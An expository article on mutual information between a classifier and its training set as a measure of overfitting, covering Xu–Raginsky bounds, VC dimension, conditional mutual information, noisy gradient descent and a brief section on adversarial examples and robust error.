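# Mutual information between a classifier and its training set as a measure of overfitting and adversarial vulnerability

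## Overfitting, mutual information and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog". In machine learning, an algorithm builds a classifier from example inputs and their correct labels, adjusting it until its answers fit the examples. The resulting classifier can fail in two ways, each with its own large literature. It may overfit, which means that it does well on the examples it was fitted to and worse on new ones. It may also mislabel adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount.

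Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures how strongly two random variables depend on each other. Since about 2016, learning theorists have applied it to the dependence between a trained model and its training data. They hope that this dependence measures overfitting and therefore also indicates vulnerability to adversarial examples.

### The generalization gap

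Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use the standard set-up of statistical learning theory. The training set S consists of n labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, called the population. The learning algorithm takes S and returns a classifier W. The algorithm is usually randomized, since a neural network starts from random weights and processes its examples in random order.

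The population error L(W) is the chance that W mislabels a fresh example. The training error Lₛ(W) is the share of the n training examples that it mislabels. The generalization gap is the difference:

gap = L(W) − Lₛ(W)

Practitioners cannot compute L(W) exactly because the population is unknown, so they estimate it on examples kept out of training. Xu and Raginsky treat the gap as the measure of overfitting. A classifier with a small gap can still be poor. One that errs on 30% of both the training examples and new ones has no gap, but it is much worse than one that errs on 0% of the training examples and 8% of new ones.

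Networks trained on noise are at the other extreme. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recounts experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on real inputs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new examples stayed at chance. With two equally common labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 50 percentage points, and everything the network learned was specific to its sample. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes overfitting in these terms, as a model's excessive dependence on its particular training set. Making this description precise requires a measure of dependence.

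### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity A that takes the value a with probability P(a), it is

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit with a base-2 logarithm, or about 0.69 nats with the natural logarithm. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B.

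The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under Q. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, warn against treating it as a distance because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ.

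Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning the other:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

The mutual information between A and B is also the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent.

Suppose a training set holds one example, a fair coin decides its label, and the algorithm returns a classifier that gives this label to every input. Seeing the classifier removes an observer's 1 bit of uncertainty about the training label, so I(W;S) is 1 bit. The KL formula gives the same value, because the two matching pairs of label and classifier each have probability 1/2, independence would give each of them 1/4, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1. A classifier fixed before the coin toss carries 0 bits, whatever label it gives. The classifier carries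 about half a bit if the algorithm copies the label but gets it wrong 11% of the time, and n bits if the algorithm memorizes n independent coin-toss labels.

The model-data information, I(W;S), is a property of a learning procedure applied to a population, not of a single trained network. It depends on the models the algorithm would have returned from other training sets, and a single set of weights is only one draw from the distribution of possible models. Simeone and Romano point out that I(W;S) equals the average KL divergence between the algorithm's output distribution on a given training set and its output distribution averaged over all training sets. Few people can compute the averaged distribution for a real network, but they can substitute another fixed distribution. A formula that Xu and Raginsky use shows that this substitution can only make the result larger.

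I(W;S) is also infinite when a deterministic algorithm turns continuous data into continuous weights, however well the model generalizes. Conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020, avoids this problem. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) describes the construction. For each of n sampled pairs of examples, a hidden fair coin flip decides which example goes into the training set. CMI measures how much the model reveals about the flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It never exceeds n bits because there are only n flips.

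### Information about the dataset and information about one input

In deep learning, "mutual information" also commonly refers to I(X;T), which is easy to confuse with I(W;S). With the weights held fixed, I(X;T) measures how much information a hidden layer's activations T contain about the single input X being processed, whereas I(W;S) measures how much information the weights W contain about the whole training set S.

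Either I(W;S) or I(X;T) can be zero while the other is positive. A network frozen at random weights has I(W;S) = 0, but its first layer may preserve all the information in the input, which makes I(X;T) as large as it can be. In the coin-copying classifier, W carries 1 bit about the training set, but the classifier gives every input the same answer, so its output carries no information about the input.

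Much of the confusion comes from a well-known explanation of deep learning by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. As *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility* (2020) summarizes it, training first raises the mutual information between a network's input and its output, then lowers it as the network drops relations irrelevant to the task, which improves generalization. This theory concerns I(X;T). The same paper reports that mutual information between inputs and the output layer correlates strongly with the success of membership inference, the task of guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. The correlations were 0.966, 0.996 and 0.955 on three image datasets. They show that information about inputs was associated with leakage about the training set in the networks tested, but they are not measurements of I(W;S), even though membership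 inference concerns the training set.

The mutual information I(X;Y) between an input and its correct label does not depend on a trained model. *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* (2022) proposes training classifiers by estimating this quantity, and mentions earlier work that constructs adversarial attacks by minimizing it. Such work connects information theory with adversarial examples, but does not establish whether a model that depends more on its training set is easier to fool.

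### VC dimension

An older way to bound the generalization gap considers the whole class of classifiers that the algorithm could return, rather than the algorithm itself. For classifiers with two labels, the bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points, some classifier in the class produces that labeling.

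A threshold classifier on a line assigns 1 to points at or above some cut-off and 0 to points below it. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that the class of such classifiers has VC dimension 1. A single point can get either label, because the cut-off can lie on either side of it, but with two points, no cut-off gives 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals on a line and 3 for straight lines in the plane. It often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a class of sine waves whose only parameter is frequency and whose VC dimension is infinite.

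A finite VC dimension d yields what theorists call uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the training set, every classifier w in the class satisfies

|L(w) − Lₛ(w)| ≤ √( C (d + log(1/β)) / n )

where C is a universal constant. In words, the worst gap anywhere in the class is of order √(d/n), so four times as many examples halve the bound. Hellström and colleagues give the intuition: the class can adapt itself freely to about d of the examples, and the other n − d then provide a reasonable estimate of the population error.

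Sutherland proves a slightly looser version with explicit constants, in which the expected worst gap is at most √( (2d/n)(log n + 1 − log d) ). With 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.045 for thresholds and about 0.81 for a class of VC dimension 1,000. The second value guarantees little, since no gap can exceed 1. The bound is weaker still for large neural networks. For networks of simple on-off units with p weights, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order p log p, so the bound is informative only when the number of examples is at least comparable to the number of weights. Many networks in use generalize well despite having far more weights than examples, which is a large part of why theorists looked for measures that take the algorithm and the data into account.

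### Adversarial examples and robust error

The generalization gap compares a classifier's error on its training inputs with its error on new inputs from the same population. Adversarial examples raise a different problem, because an attacker chooses the input. The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. SecurityWeek's article on an earlier edition describes the relevant class, evasion attacks, which alter an input to change the system's response. The article gives the example of confusing lane markings aimed at autonomous vehicles.

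The perturbation budget ε limits the size ‖δ‖ of the change δ that an attacker may make to an input. For images, ‖δ‖ is often the largest change to any one pixel. The budget should be small enough that the correct label stays the same. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that the classifier gets wrong. The robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one such δ exists. It is never lower than the ordinary error, since δ = 0 is within the budget. Robust error is harder to measure than ordinary error because an attack can miss a harmful δ, so experiments with attacks give only a lower bound. The robust generalization gap is the robust error on new examples minus the robust error on the training examples.

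The most direct defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss ℓ small on the training examples, where the loss is a smooth stand-in for error. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimize over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This is a min-max problem. In practice, training alternates between a few steps that change each input to raise the loss and a step that changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

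A threshold classifier illustrates the purpose of adversarial training. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over two stretches of a line, from 0 to 0.4 with label 0 and from 0.6 to 1 with label 1, and an attacker can move each input by at most 0.05. A cut-off at 0.41 classifies every unaltered input correctly, including new ones. But the attacker can push every input between 0.36 and 0.4 across it, and these make up 5% of the population, so the robust error is 5%. A cut-off at 0.5 has a robust error of zero. Ordinary training that counts only mistakes does not distinguish between the two cut-offs, whereas adversarial training favours cut-offs that are not too close to the training examples.

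### The two claims

The mutual information between a model and its training data has been proposed as a measure of overfitting. Xu and Raginsky (2017) gave this claim its present form, that the less information an algorithm extracts from its dataset, the less it overfits. They proved that, for errors between 0 and 1, the expected gap between training and test error is at most √( I(W;S) / (2n) ), where I(W;S) is the mutual information in nats between the model W and its training set S of n examples. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) offers the same intuition and identifies controlling I(W;S) as the main difficulty in getting useful guarantees from it.

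The theorem guarantees a small generalization gap when the mutual information is low, but it does not rule out a small gap when the mutual information is high. Mutual information would measure overfitting only if the gap rose and fell with it, which is a stronger claim than the theorem.

The vulnerability claim is that overfitting makes a classifier easy to fool. This is plausible because a model that fits chance features of its training sample may end up with an irregular decision boundary that passes close to many ordinary inputs, so that a small perturbation moves them across it. If so, whatever reduces overfitting, such as more data, should also reduce robust error. However, "overfitting" can mean either the ordinary generalization gap or the robust one, and evidence for the claim in one sense does not necessarily support it in the other.

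If both claims held in their strong forms, a high I(W;S) would be a warning sign of adversarial vulnerability. But this link does not follow from the definitions. If someone fixes a classifier's cut-off at 0.41 before seeing any data, I(W;S) is zero bits and there is no generalization gap, yet an attacker can still fool the classifier on 5% of inputs. Whether the link holds for classifiers trained in practice is an empirical question.

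## The case for mutual information as a measure of overfitting

### Picking a result after seeing the data

The claim that mutual information measures overfitting grew out of a problem in statistics. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, describe an analyst who has weight measurements and gene readings from 1,000 people, computes how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change, and reports the gene with the strongest correlation. That gene's correlation tends to be weaker in later studies because it ranked first partly by chance. The reported figure is therefore too high on average, even if each of the 2,000 estimates is unbiased.

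Training a classifier creates the same bias. A learning algorithm compares many candidate classifiers on one sample and returns one with a low training error. That error is low partly by luck, and the generalization gap is the amount due to luck.

Russo and Zou wanted a bound that would cover any way of choosing, including an analyst who looks at plots, drops some genes and changes plans halfway. They suppose that the analyst could report any of m statistics φ₁, …, φₘ, whose true means are μ₁, …, μₘ, and write T for the index of the one reported. Their bound on the bias is

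|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √( 2 I(T;φ) )

Here I(T;φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the values of all m statistics. The constant σ limits how much each statistic varies from sample to sample. Each statistic must be σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its deviation U from its mean satisfies E[exp(λU)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ. A normal variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and any bounded variable satisfies it for a large enough σ.

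If the analyst settles on a statistic before seeing the data, I(T;φ) is zero and there is no bias. At the other extreme, all m statistics are independent normal noise with mean zero, and the analyst reports the largest. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the information is log m and the bound on the bias is σ√(2 log m). With 1,000 statistics, the bound is 3.72σ, while the true average of the largest is about 3.24σ. The ratio of the bound to the true average approaches 1 as m grows. If the analyst instead reports one of the 100 largest at random, the information falls to log 10 and the bound to 2.15σ, against a true average of about 1.75σ. Information tracks the bias closely in these examples, and the theory offers no better support for the strong form of the claim.

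### From reported results to trained classifiers

Xu and Raginsky extended the argument to a training set S and a classifier W chosen from a class of any size, including an infinite one. A version of their proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any two distributions P and Q, and any function F for which the averages are finite,

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − log E_Q[exp(F)]

In words, a function can only be much larger on average under P than under Q if the two distributions are far apart. Let P be the joint distribution of training sets and the classifiers trained on them. Let Q pair each classifier with an unrelated training set of the same size. The divergence D(P‖Q) is then I(W;S). Taking F to be a positive number λ times the gap L(W) − Lₛ(W) gives

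I(W;S) ≥ λ E[gap] − log E_Q[exp(λ · gap)]

The last term is easy to control because, under Q, the classifier has never seen the training set it is paired with. Its error on that set is an ordinary average of n independent losses, and its gap is zero on average. If the loss on one example is σ-sub-Gaussian, the average of n losses is sub-Gaussian with the smaller constant σ/√n, so the last term is at most λ²σ²/(2n). Rearranging gives

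E[gap] ≤ I(W;S)/λ + λσ²/(2n)

This holds for every positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2n I(W;S))/σ, where its two terms are equal. The same argument with a negative λ covers negative gaps, so

|E[gap]| ≤ √( 2σ² I(W;S) / n )

A loss that always lies between a and b is sub-Gaussian with constant σ = (b − a)/2. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, σ is 1/2 and the bound becomes √( I(W;S) / (2n) ).

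Suppose that n is 10,000 and the algorithm returns whichever of 1,024 fixed classifiers makes the fewest training errors. W has only 1,024 possible values, so I(W;S) is at most log 1,024, or 6.93 nats, and the expected gap is at most 0.019. The gap can come close to this bound. If the labels are coin tosses and the 1,024 classifiers make their errors independently, the lowest training error is about 0.016 below one half by luck, and since the true error is one half, the gap is also about 0.016.

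Now suppose that the 10,000 inputs are fixed, their labels are coin tosses, and the algorithm stores every label. The mutual information is 10,000 log 2, or 6,931 nats, and the bound is 0.59. The true gap is 0.5, because the classifier makes no errors on the training set and gets half of any fresh labels wrong. The bound is only about 18% too high, but it is useless as a guarantee because it allows an error of 0.59 on fresh labels, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

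### Why the information can be small

The number of classifiers only limits how large I(W;S) can be. The information is at most the entropy H(W), which is well below log 1,024 if the algorithm returns some classifiers much more often than others. Suppose one of the 1,024 is clearly better than the rest, so that the algorithm returns it on 99% of training sets, and the others share the remaining 1% equally. H(W) is then 0.125 nats, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.019 to 0.0025. The bound falls even though the class is the same size, because chance features of the sample rarely affect which classifier the algorithm returns.

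Russo and Zou simulated a similar case with 1,000 normal statistics, all but one with mean zero. As they raised the remaining mean from 1 to 4 standard deviations, both the entropy of the choice and the bias fell. They distinguish the signal in a dataset, which would reappear if the study were repeated, from the noise, which would not. A classifier that learns a strong pattern in the population is nearly the same whichever sample it was trained on, so it carries little information about any particular sample. Low mutual information therefore does not mean the algorithm has learned little.

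The main advantage of mutual information over bounds that depend only on the class of classifiers is that its value also depends on the algorithm and the population. The same network can therefore have a small bound when it learns real labels and a large one when it memorizes random labels. Russo and Zou proved that VC dimension also limits the mutual information, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Adding noise to training

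An algorithm can also lower the information by choosing less sharply. Xu and Raginsky asked which algorithm achieves the best balance between training error and a penalty on information. If an upper bound that does not depend on the unknown population replaces I(W;S) in the penalty, the answer is the Gibbs algorithm. It returns classifier w with probability proportional to

Q(w) exp( −γ Lₛ(w) )

where Q is a preference fixed in advance and γ sets how much the training data count. At γ = 0 the algorithm ignores the data, and as γ grows it settles on the classifier with the lowest training error. I(W;S) is at most 2γ, and a sharper analysis that Xu and Raginsky cite limits the expected gap to γ/(2n). With γ = 100 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.005.

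Limiting the information worsens the fit. For 1,024 equally preferred classifiers, the expected population error is guaranteed to be at most (log 1,024)/γ + γ/(2n) above that of the best classifier. At γ = 100 the terms are 0.069 and 0.005. Only the second term bounds the gap between training and population error, so the guarantee on that gap is very good, but the guarantee on the population error itself is mediocre. Minimizing the information alone would be a mistake, because an algorithm can reduce it to zero by ignoring its data.

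Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, analysed versions that add normal noise to the weights at every step. Let d be the number of weights, ηₜ the step size, G the greatest possible length of the gradient, and τₜ the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. Then

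I(W;S) ≤ Σₜ (d/2) log( 1 + ηₜ²G² / (d τₜ²) )

The proof treats each step as a message sent through a noisy channel. A step can reveal no more about its examples than a signal of length ηₜG can convey through noise of strength τₜ, which is at most ηₜ²G²/(2τₜ²). The chain rule for mutual information allows these bounds to be added up over all the steps.

If every gradient step is at most a tenth as long as τₜ, for example, each step adds at most 0.005 nats. After 10,000 steps the total is at most 50 nats, and with 10,000 examples the bound on the gap is 0.05. But in a network with a million weights, noise of size τₜ in every weight has a total length of about 1,000τₜ, which is at least 10,000 times the length of the gradient step. Few networks would learn anything with that much noise. Practitioners who add noise usually add far less, and often reduce it as the training set grows. Bu, Zou and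 Veeravalli (2019) point out in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* that when the noise is reduced this way, the bound no longer shrinks as n increases.

The qualitative link between I(W;S) and overfitting is more reliable than the numbers. Simeone and Romano interpret several standard remedies for overfitting as ways to reduce I(W;S). These include adding noise to the gradients and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

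### One example at a time

Bu and colleagues also found a way to tighten the bound itself. (Their Zou is Shaofeng Zou, not the James Zou who worked with Russo.) The gap is an average over examples: for each training example, it compares the loss on that example with the loss on a fresh one. It should therefore be enough to know how much the classifier depends on each example separately. Applying the earlier proof to one example Zᵢ at a time gives

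|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √( 2σ² I(W;Zᵢ) )

This bound is never worse than the one with I(W;S), because when the examples are independent, the information about each example, added up, cannot exceed the information about all of them together. It can also be much better. Suppose that the labels are coin tosses, and the algorithm returns a classifier that gives every input the label 1 if the number of 1s in the training set is odd, and 0 otherwise. The classifier carries one bit of information about the training set. But if there are at least two examples, it carries none about any single example, since the other labels still make both results equally likely. The new bound is therefore zero, which equals the expected gap.

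The per-example bound is also useful when I(W;S) is infinite. Bu and colleagues give a simple example of this, in which the algorithm estimates the mean of a normal distribution by averaging n draws, and the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a draw. Each draw has little influence on the average, so I(W;Zᵢ) is small. In one dimension it is ½ log(n/(n − 1)), or about 0.00005 nats for 10,000 draws.

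Even so, the resulting bound is far from tight. For n draws with variance v, the bound is about v√(2/n), whereas the true gap is 2v/n. With 10,000 draws these are about 0.014v and 0.0002v, so the bound is about 70 times too large, and the ratio grows with the sample size. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example to show that such bounds are not tight in general. It also proves new bounds for problems that meet an extra condition. In these bounds, the information term directly determines how fast the bound shrinks.

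### Ordinary gradient descent

Most networks train without added noise, which leaves the information potentially infinite and Pensia and colleagues' formula inapplicable. Neu and colleagues found a way round this in 2021 by adding the noise only in the proof. The real training run proceeds as usual, and the proof follows an imaginary copy of the weights that takes the same steps but also receives random noise. The noise makes the information in the copy finite. In the version that Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, take as their starting point, which is due to Wang and Mao, the bound has the form

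E[gap] ≤ √( (σ²/n) Σₜ E‖gₜ − E[gₜ]‖² / τₜ² ) + penalty

where gₜ is the change to the weights at step t and τₜ is the size of the imaginary noise. The square root limits the information in the noisy copy. The penalty accounts for the difference between the copy and the real weights, and equals the amount by which the noise raises the training loss minus the amount by which it raises the population loss. More noise makes the square root smaller and usually makes the penalty larger. The best compromise is good when the weights lie in a flat region, where moving them hardly changes the loss.

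Peng and colleagues tested this bound on ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. As they reduced the number of examples used in each training step, the true gap shrank but the bound grew. They then derived a new bound, in which the imaginary copy can also shift in a way that depends on the data and the whole course of training. This bound was only a few per cent above the true gap over a range of settings, and it followed changes in the gap well. The experiments used a capped cross-entropy loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate.

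This is a large improvement on the older bounds, but it is weak evidence that mutual information measures overfitting. In the experiments, the mutual information part of the new bound was close to zero, and a penalty term made up nearly all of the total. That term depends on the slope of the population loss, which Peng and colleagues had to estimate on images kept out of training. So the bound is accurate mostly because it directly measures how differently the network's loss behaves on training data and on new data.

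The 2026 paper *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* gives another bound, which lets the imaginary noise at each step depend on earlier weights and gradients, much as popular training methods adapt their step sizes. The noise then also depends on the training data, so the bound generally includes an additional KL divergence to account for this.

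### Data augmentation

Augmentation, a common remedy for overfitting, means training on altered copies of the examples, such as slightly rotated images, with the same labels. On the information account, it helps because a model that has to work for many versions of an image retains less about the original. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* that averaging over the alterations never increases the information about an example, provided that the alterations leave the population unchanged. They also report that augmentation reduced the information when they applied small rotations and shifts to images of handwritten digits and clothing.

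Real alterations usually change the population slightly, so the bound on the gap has three terms. The first is the familiar term for information about the training set. The second accounts for the model's dependence on which alterations were sampled, and it shrinks as the number of altered copies grows. The third is proportional to √(2D), where D is the KL divergence of the original population from the altered one, and more data does not reduce it.

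The worked example again estimates the mean of a normal distribution, this time with random noise added to each draw as the augmentation. Stronger noise lowers the information about each draw but raises the total bound, because it moves the altered population away from the real one. If the noise is as large as the natural spread of the data, the population term in one dimension is 0.44 times the sub-Gaussian constant, whatever the sample size. Reducing information about the training set therefore gives a better guarantee only if the method does not distort the task.

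### A one-sided bound on an average

None of these upper limits implies that a model with high mutual information overfits, and Russo and Zou give a natural example in which it does not. An analyst measures many biological markers, picks the one whose readings vary most, and reports its average. The choice may depend heavily on the data, but for normally distributed readings the sample average is independent of the sample variance, so the reported average is unbiased. Russo and Zou's bound is zero here because it includes only the information that the choice carries about the averages, whereas I(W;S) also includes harmless dependence on the training set. Xu and Raginsky preferred I(W;S) because it is easier to evaluate and more useful for designing algorithms.

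Russo and Zou proved a converse for one family of problems, in which high information does imply a large error. If the statistics are independent normal variables with variance 1 and any means, and the analyst reports the largest, then the expected squared error of the report is between H(T)/8 − 2.5 and 10 H(T) + 1.5. The constants are loose, and the lower bound is positive only when H(T) exceeds 20 nats, which requires almost half a billion candidates. No comparable converse holds for learning algorithms in general. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) present a problem in which most information bounds fail although older methods succeed.

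The bound also concerns the average gap over all the training sets that the population could have produced, and positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average. Xu and Raginsky showed that the average absolute gap, which rules out such cancellation, is at most √( (I(W;S) + log 2) / (2n) ) for 0–1 loss. For the best of 1,024 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this raises the limit only from 0.0186 to 0.0195.

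A guarantee for a single training run is much looser. Xu and Raginsky's version divides the information by β to hold with probability 1 − β. With the same 1,024 classifiers and 95% confidence, the limit on the gap rises to 0.17, about nine times the limit on the average. PAC-Bayesian bounds, an older family that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues treat alongside these, avoid most of this increase. They replace I(W;S) with the KL divergence between the algorithm's output distribution on the actual training set and a distribution fixed in advance, and they depend on β only through log(1/β). Most of them still average over the classifiers that a randomized algorithm might return from that training set, so a guarantee for the one classifier actually used requires another variant.

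## How mutual information compares with VC dimension

Unlike VC dimension, I(W;S) depends on the algorithm and the population. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) analyses a problem that shows how much this difference can matter. Each input is a string of d random bits. Each classifier corresponds to a subset of the d positions and outputs 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. The class contains 2ᵈ classifiers and has VC dimension d.

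Suppose that d = 20, that there are n = 40 training examples, and that the algorithm returns a classifier with the fewest training errors. In the first case, one of the classifiers generates the true labels. Every other classifier agrees with each label half the time, so it fits all 40 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. There are about a million others, so the chance that any of them fits all 40 is less than one in a million. The algorithm therefore returns the same classifier from almost every training set. I(W;S) is at most 0.00003 nats, and the bound √( I(W;S) / (2n) ) on the expected gap is about 0.0006.

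If the labels are coin tosses instead, I(W;S) can be as high as log 2²⁰, or 13.9 nats, which gives a bound of 0.42. The true gap is about 0.36, because the best of a million classifiers gets only five or six of the 40 labels wrong. Sutherland's bound, which uses only the VC dimension and the number of examples, is 1.3 in both cases, so it guarantees nothing. No bound based only on those two quantities could be below 0.36 in either case, because it must also hold for the coin-toss labels.

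### Counting labelings

The proof by Russo and Zou that VC dimension limits the information concerns a setting in which the n training inputs are fixed and only their labels are random. The true error of a classifier is then its expected error on fresh labels for the same inputs. Write f(x) for the list of n predictions that the trained classifier makes on these inputs, and Y for the list of training labels. The expected gap is at most

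√( I(f(x);Y) / (2n) )

This information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of different lists f(x). Without any restriction on the classifiers, there are 2ⁿ lists. A result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma says that a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)ᵈ ways when n is at least d. The number of labelings therefore grows only polynomially with n. Thresholds, for example, can label n points on a line in just n + 1 ways, one for each place where the cut-off can fall among them. It follows that

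I(f(x);Y) ≤ d log(en/d)

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound on mutual information is 79 nats, compared with 6,931 nats for unrestricted classifiers. The expected gap is then at most 0.063. Sutherland's bound is 0.126, exactly twice as large because both use the same count of labelings, but it also covers new inputs and the worst classifier in the class.

Fixing the inputs is a serious restriction. If each input determines its label, Y is not random, so the information and the gap are both zero, however badly the classifier performs on unseen inputs. A guarantee for new inputs needs I(W;S), where S includes the inputs. The number of possible labelings does not bound I(W;S), because a classifier can carry far more information than its predictions on the training inputs do.

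### Thresholds

Thresholds on a line are the standard example. Suppose a learner places the cut-off at the smallest training input with label 1. The inputs are drawn with equal probability from N evenly spaced points, the true cut-off is near the middle, and there are 1,000 training examples. The learner makes no training errors. Its population error is the share of inputs between the true cut-off and the learner's cut-off, which averages about 0.001 for any large N.

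I(W;S), however, is about log(N/1,000) + 1 nats, because the learner's cut-off is a training input, and specifying it takes more digits on a finer grid. That is 7.9 nats for a million points and 30.8 nats for 2⁵³ points, roughly the resolution of the numbers that most software uses. The bound on the gap rises from 0.063 to 0.124, but the true gap stays at about 0.001. On a continuous line the information is infinite and the bound is useless, although the VC dimension is still 1.

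Rounding the cut-off would help if the learner knew how the inputs were distributed. With evenly spread inputs, a few decimal places are enough. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this in *Learners that Use Little Information*. For any class of VC dimension d and any known distribution of inputs, if some classifier in the class generates the labels, then some learner fits its training data perfectly and carries information of order d log(n + 1) bits. The learner tries a short fixed list of classifiers that roughly covers the class, and moves to a finer list only if none of them fits.

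A learner that does not know the distribution cannot choose the right amount of rounding in advance. Rounding to three decimal places is useless if all the inputs lie between 0.5000001 and 0.5000002. Bassily and colleagues proved a related lower bound for learners that are proper, meaning they always return a member of the class, and consistent, meaning they make no training errors. For any such learner of thresholds on N points, there is a population for which I(W;S) is at least of order (log log N)/n².

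The proof for learners without randomness uses a table of cut-offs. For each pair of inputs i < j, it considers a training set with i labelled 0, j labelled 1, and all other examples at the leftmost point with label 0. The learner has to put its cut-off between i and j, and the proof enters that cut-off in row i, column j and in row j, column i. Some row must contain at least log₂ N different cut-offs, and since the table is symmetric, so must some column.

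To see why, suppose the claim holds for a domain of a given size, and join two such domains end to end. The left half has a row with many different cut-offs, all in the left half. The right half has a column with equally many, all in the right half. If the cut-off where this row and column meet is in the left half, it is new to the column, and if it is in the right half, it is new to the row. Each doubling of N therefore adds at least one cut-off to some row or column.

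The difficult population for this learner puts most of its probability on the leftmost point and a little on the inputs that produce the different cut-offs. When exactly one of those inputs appears in the training set in the right combination, the learner's cut-off reveals which one it was. This happens with probability of order 1/n², which is why the bound contains n².

*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) removed the n² by using the fact that shuffling the examples before training never increases the information. It also combined d separate threshold problems into a class of VC dimension d, for which the information is at least of order d log log(N/d). As N grows, this exceeds any limit that depends only on d and n. Livni and Moran later showed that any learner of thresholds, consistent or not, has either a large error or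 information that grows with N on some population. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) recounts this result.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the growth with N is extremely slow. For N = 2⁶⁴, log₂ log₂ N is only 6. Bassily and colleagues also showed that if a learner picks at random among the thresholds that fit its data, its output carries at most log₂ log₂ N bits about that data, plus a constant. So most of the 30.8 nats in the example come from using a learner that returns its smallest positive example.

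The class of point functions, which label a single point 1 and all others 0, also has VC dimension 1. But a point function picked at random from those that fit the data carries at most 2 bits of information about the training set, for any N, as long as the set has no more than N/2 examples. VC dimension alone therefore does not determine how much information a good learner must carry.

### Pairs of candidates and a hidden coin

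Information about the exact position of a training input is harmless in the threshold problem, and CMI leaves it out. In Steinke and Zakynthinou's construction, a hidden coin toss picks one example from each of n pairs for training, and CMI is what the classifier reveals about the tosses to an observer who sees all the pairs:

CMI = I(W; U | Z)

Here U stands for the n coin tosses and Z for the 2n candidates in the pairs. Steinke and Zakynthinou call the n candidates left out of training ghosts. The ghosts exist only in the analysis and don't affect training. The observer already knows every candidate to full precision, so all it can learn about a pair is which of the two the algorithm used. A classifier that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the rest has a CMI of k bits, even if the inputs are continuous.

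For losses between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap is

|E[gap]| ≤ √( 2 CMI / n )

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality again. On average, the gap equals the loss on the ghosts minus the loss on the training examples. If the coins were independent of W, each pair's difference in loss would be equally likely to be positive or negative, because swapping the two examples would only change its sign. The difference is never more than 1 in size, so it would be sub-Gaussian with constant 1. Xu and Raginsky's bound uses the loss on a single example, which has constant 1/2, so the CMI bound is twice as large for the same amount of information. CMI never exceeds I(W;S), but it gives a better guarantee only when it is less than a quarter of I(W;S).

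For the learner that returns its smallest positive example, CMI is far smaller. Given all 2n candidates, the cut-off can take at most 2n + 1 values, one for each candidate and one for a training set with no positive examples. CMI is therefore at most log(2n + 1), which is 7.6 nats for 1,000 training examples. The gap is then at most 0.12, however finely the line is divided.

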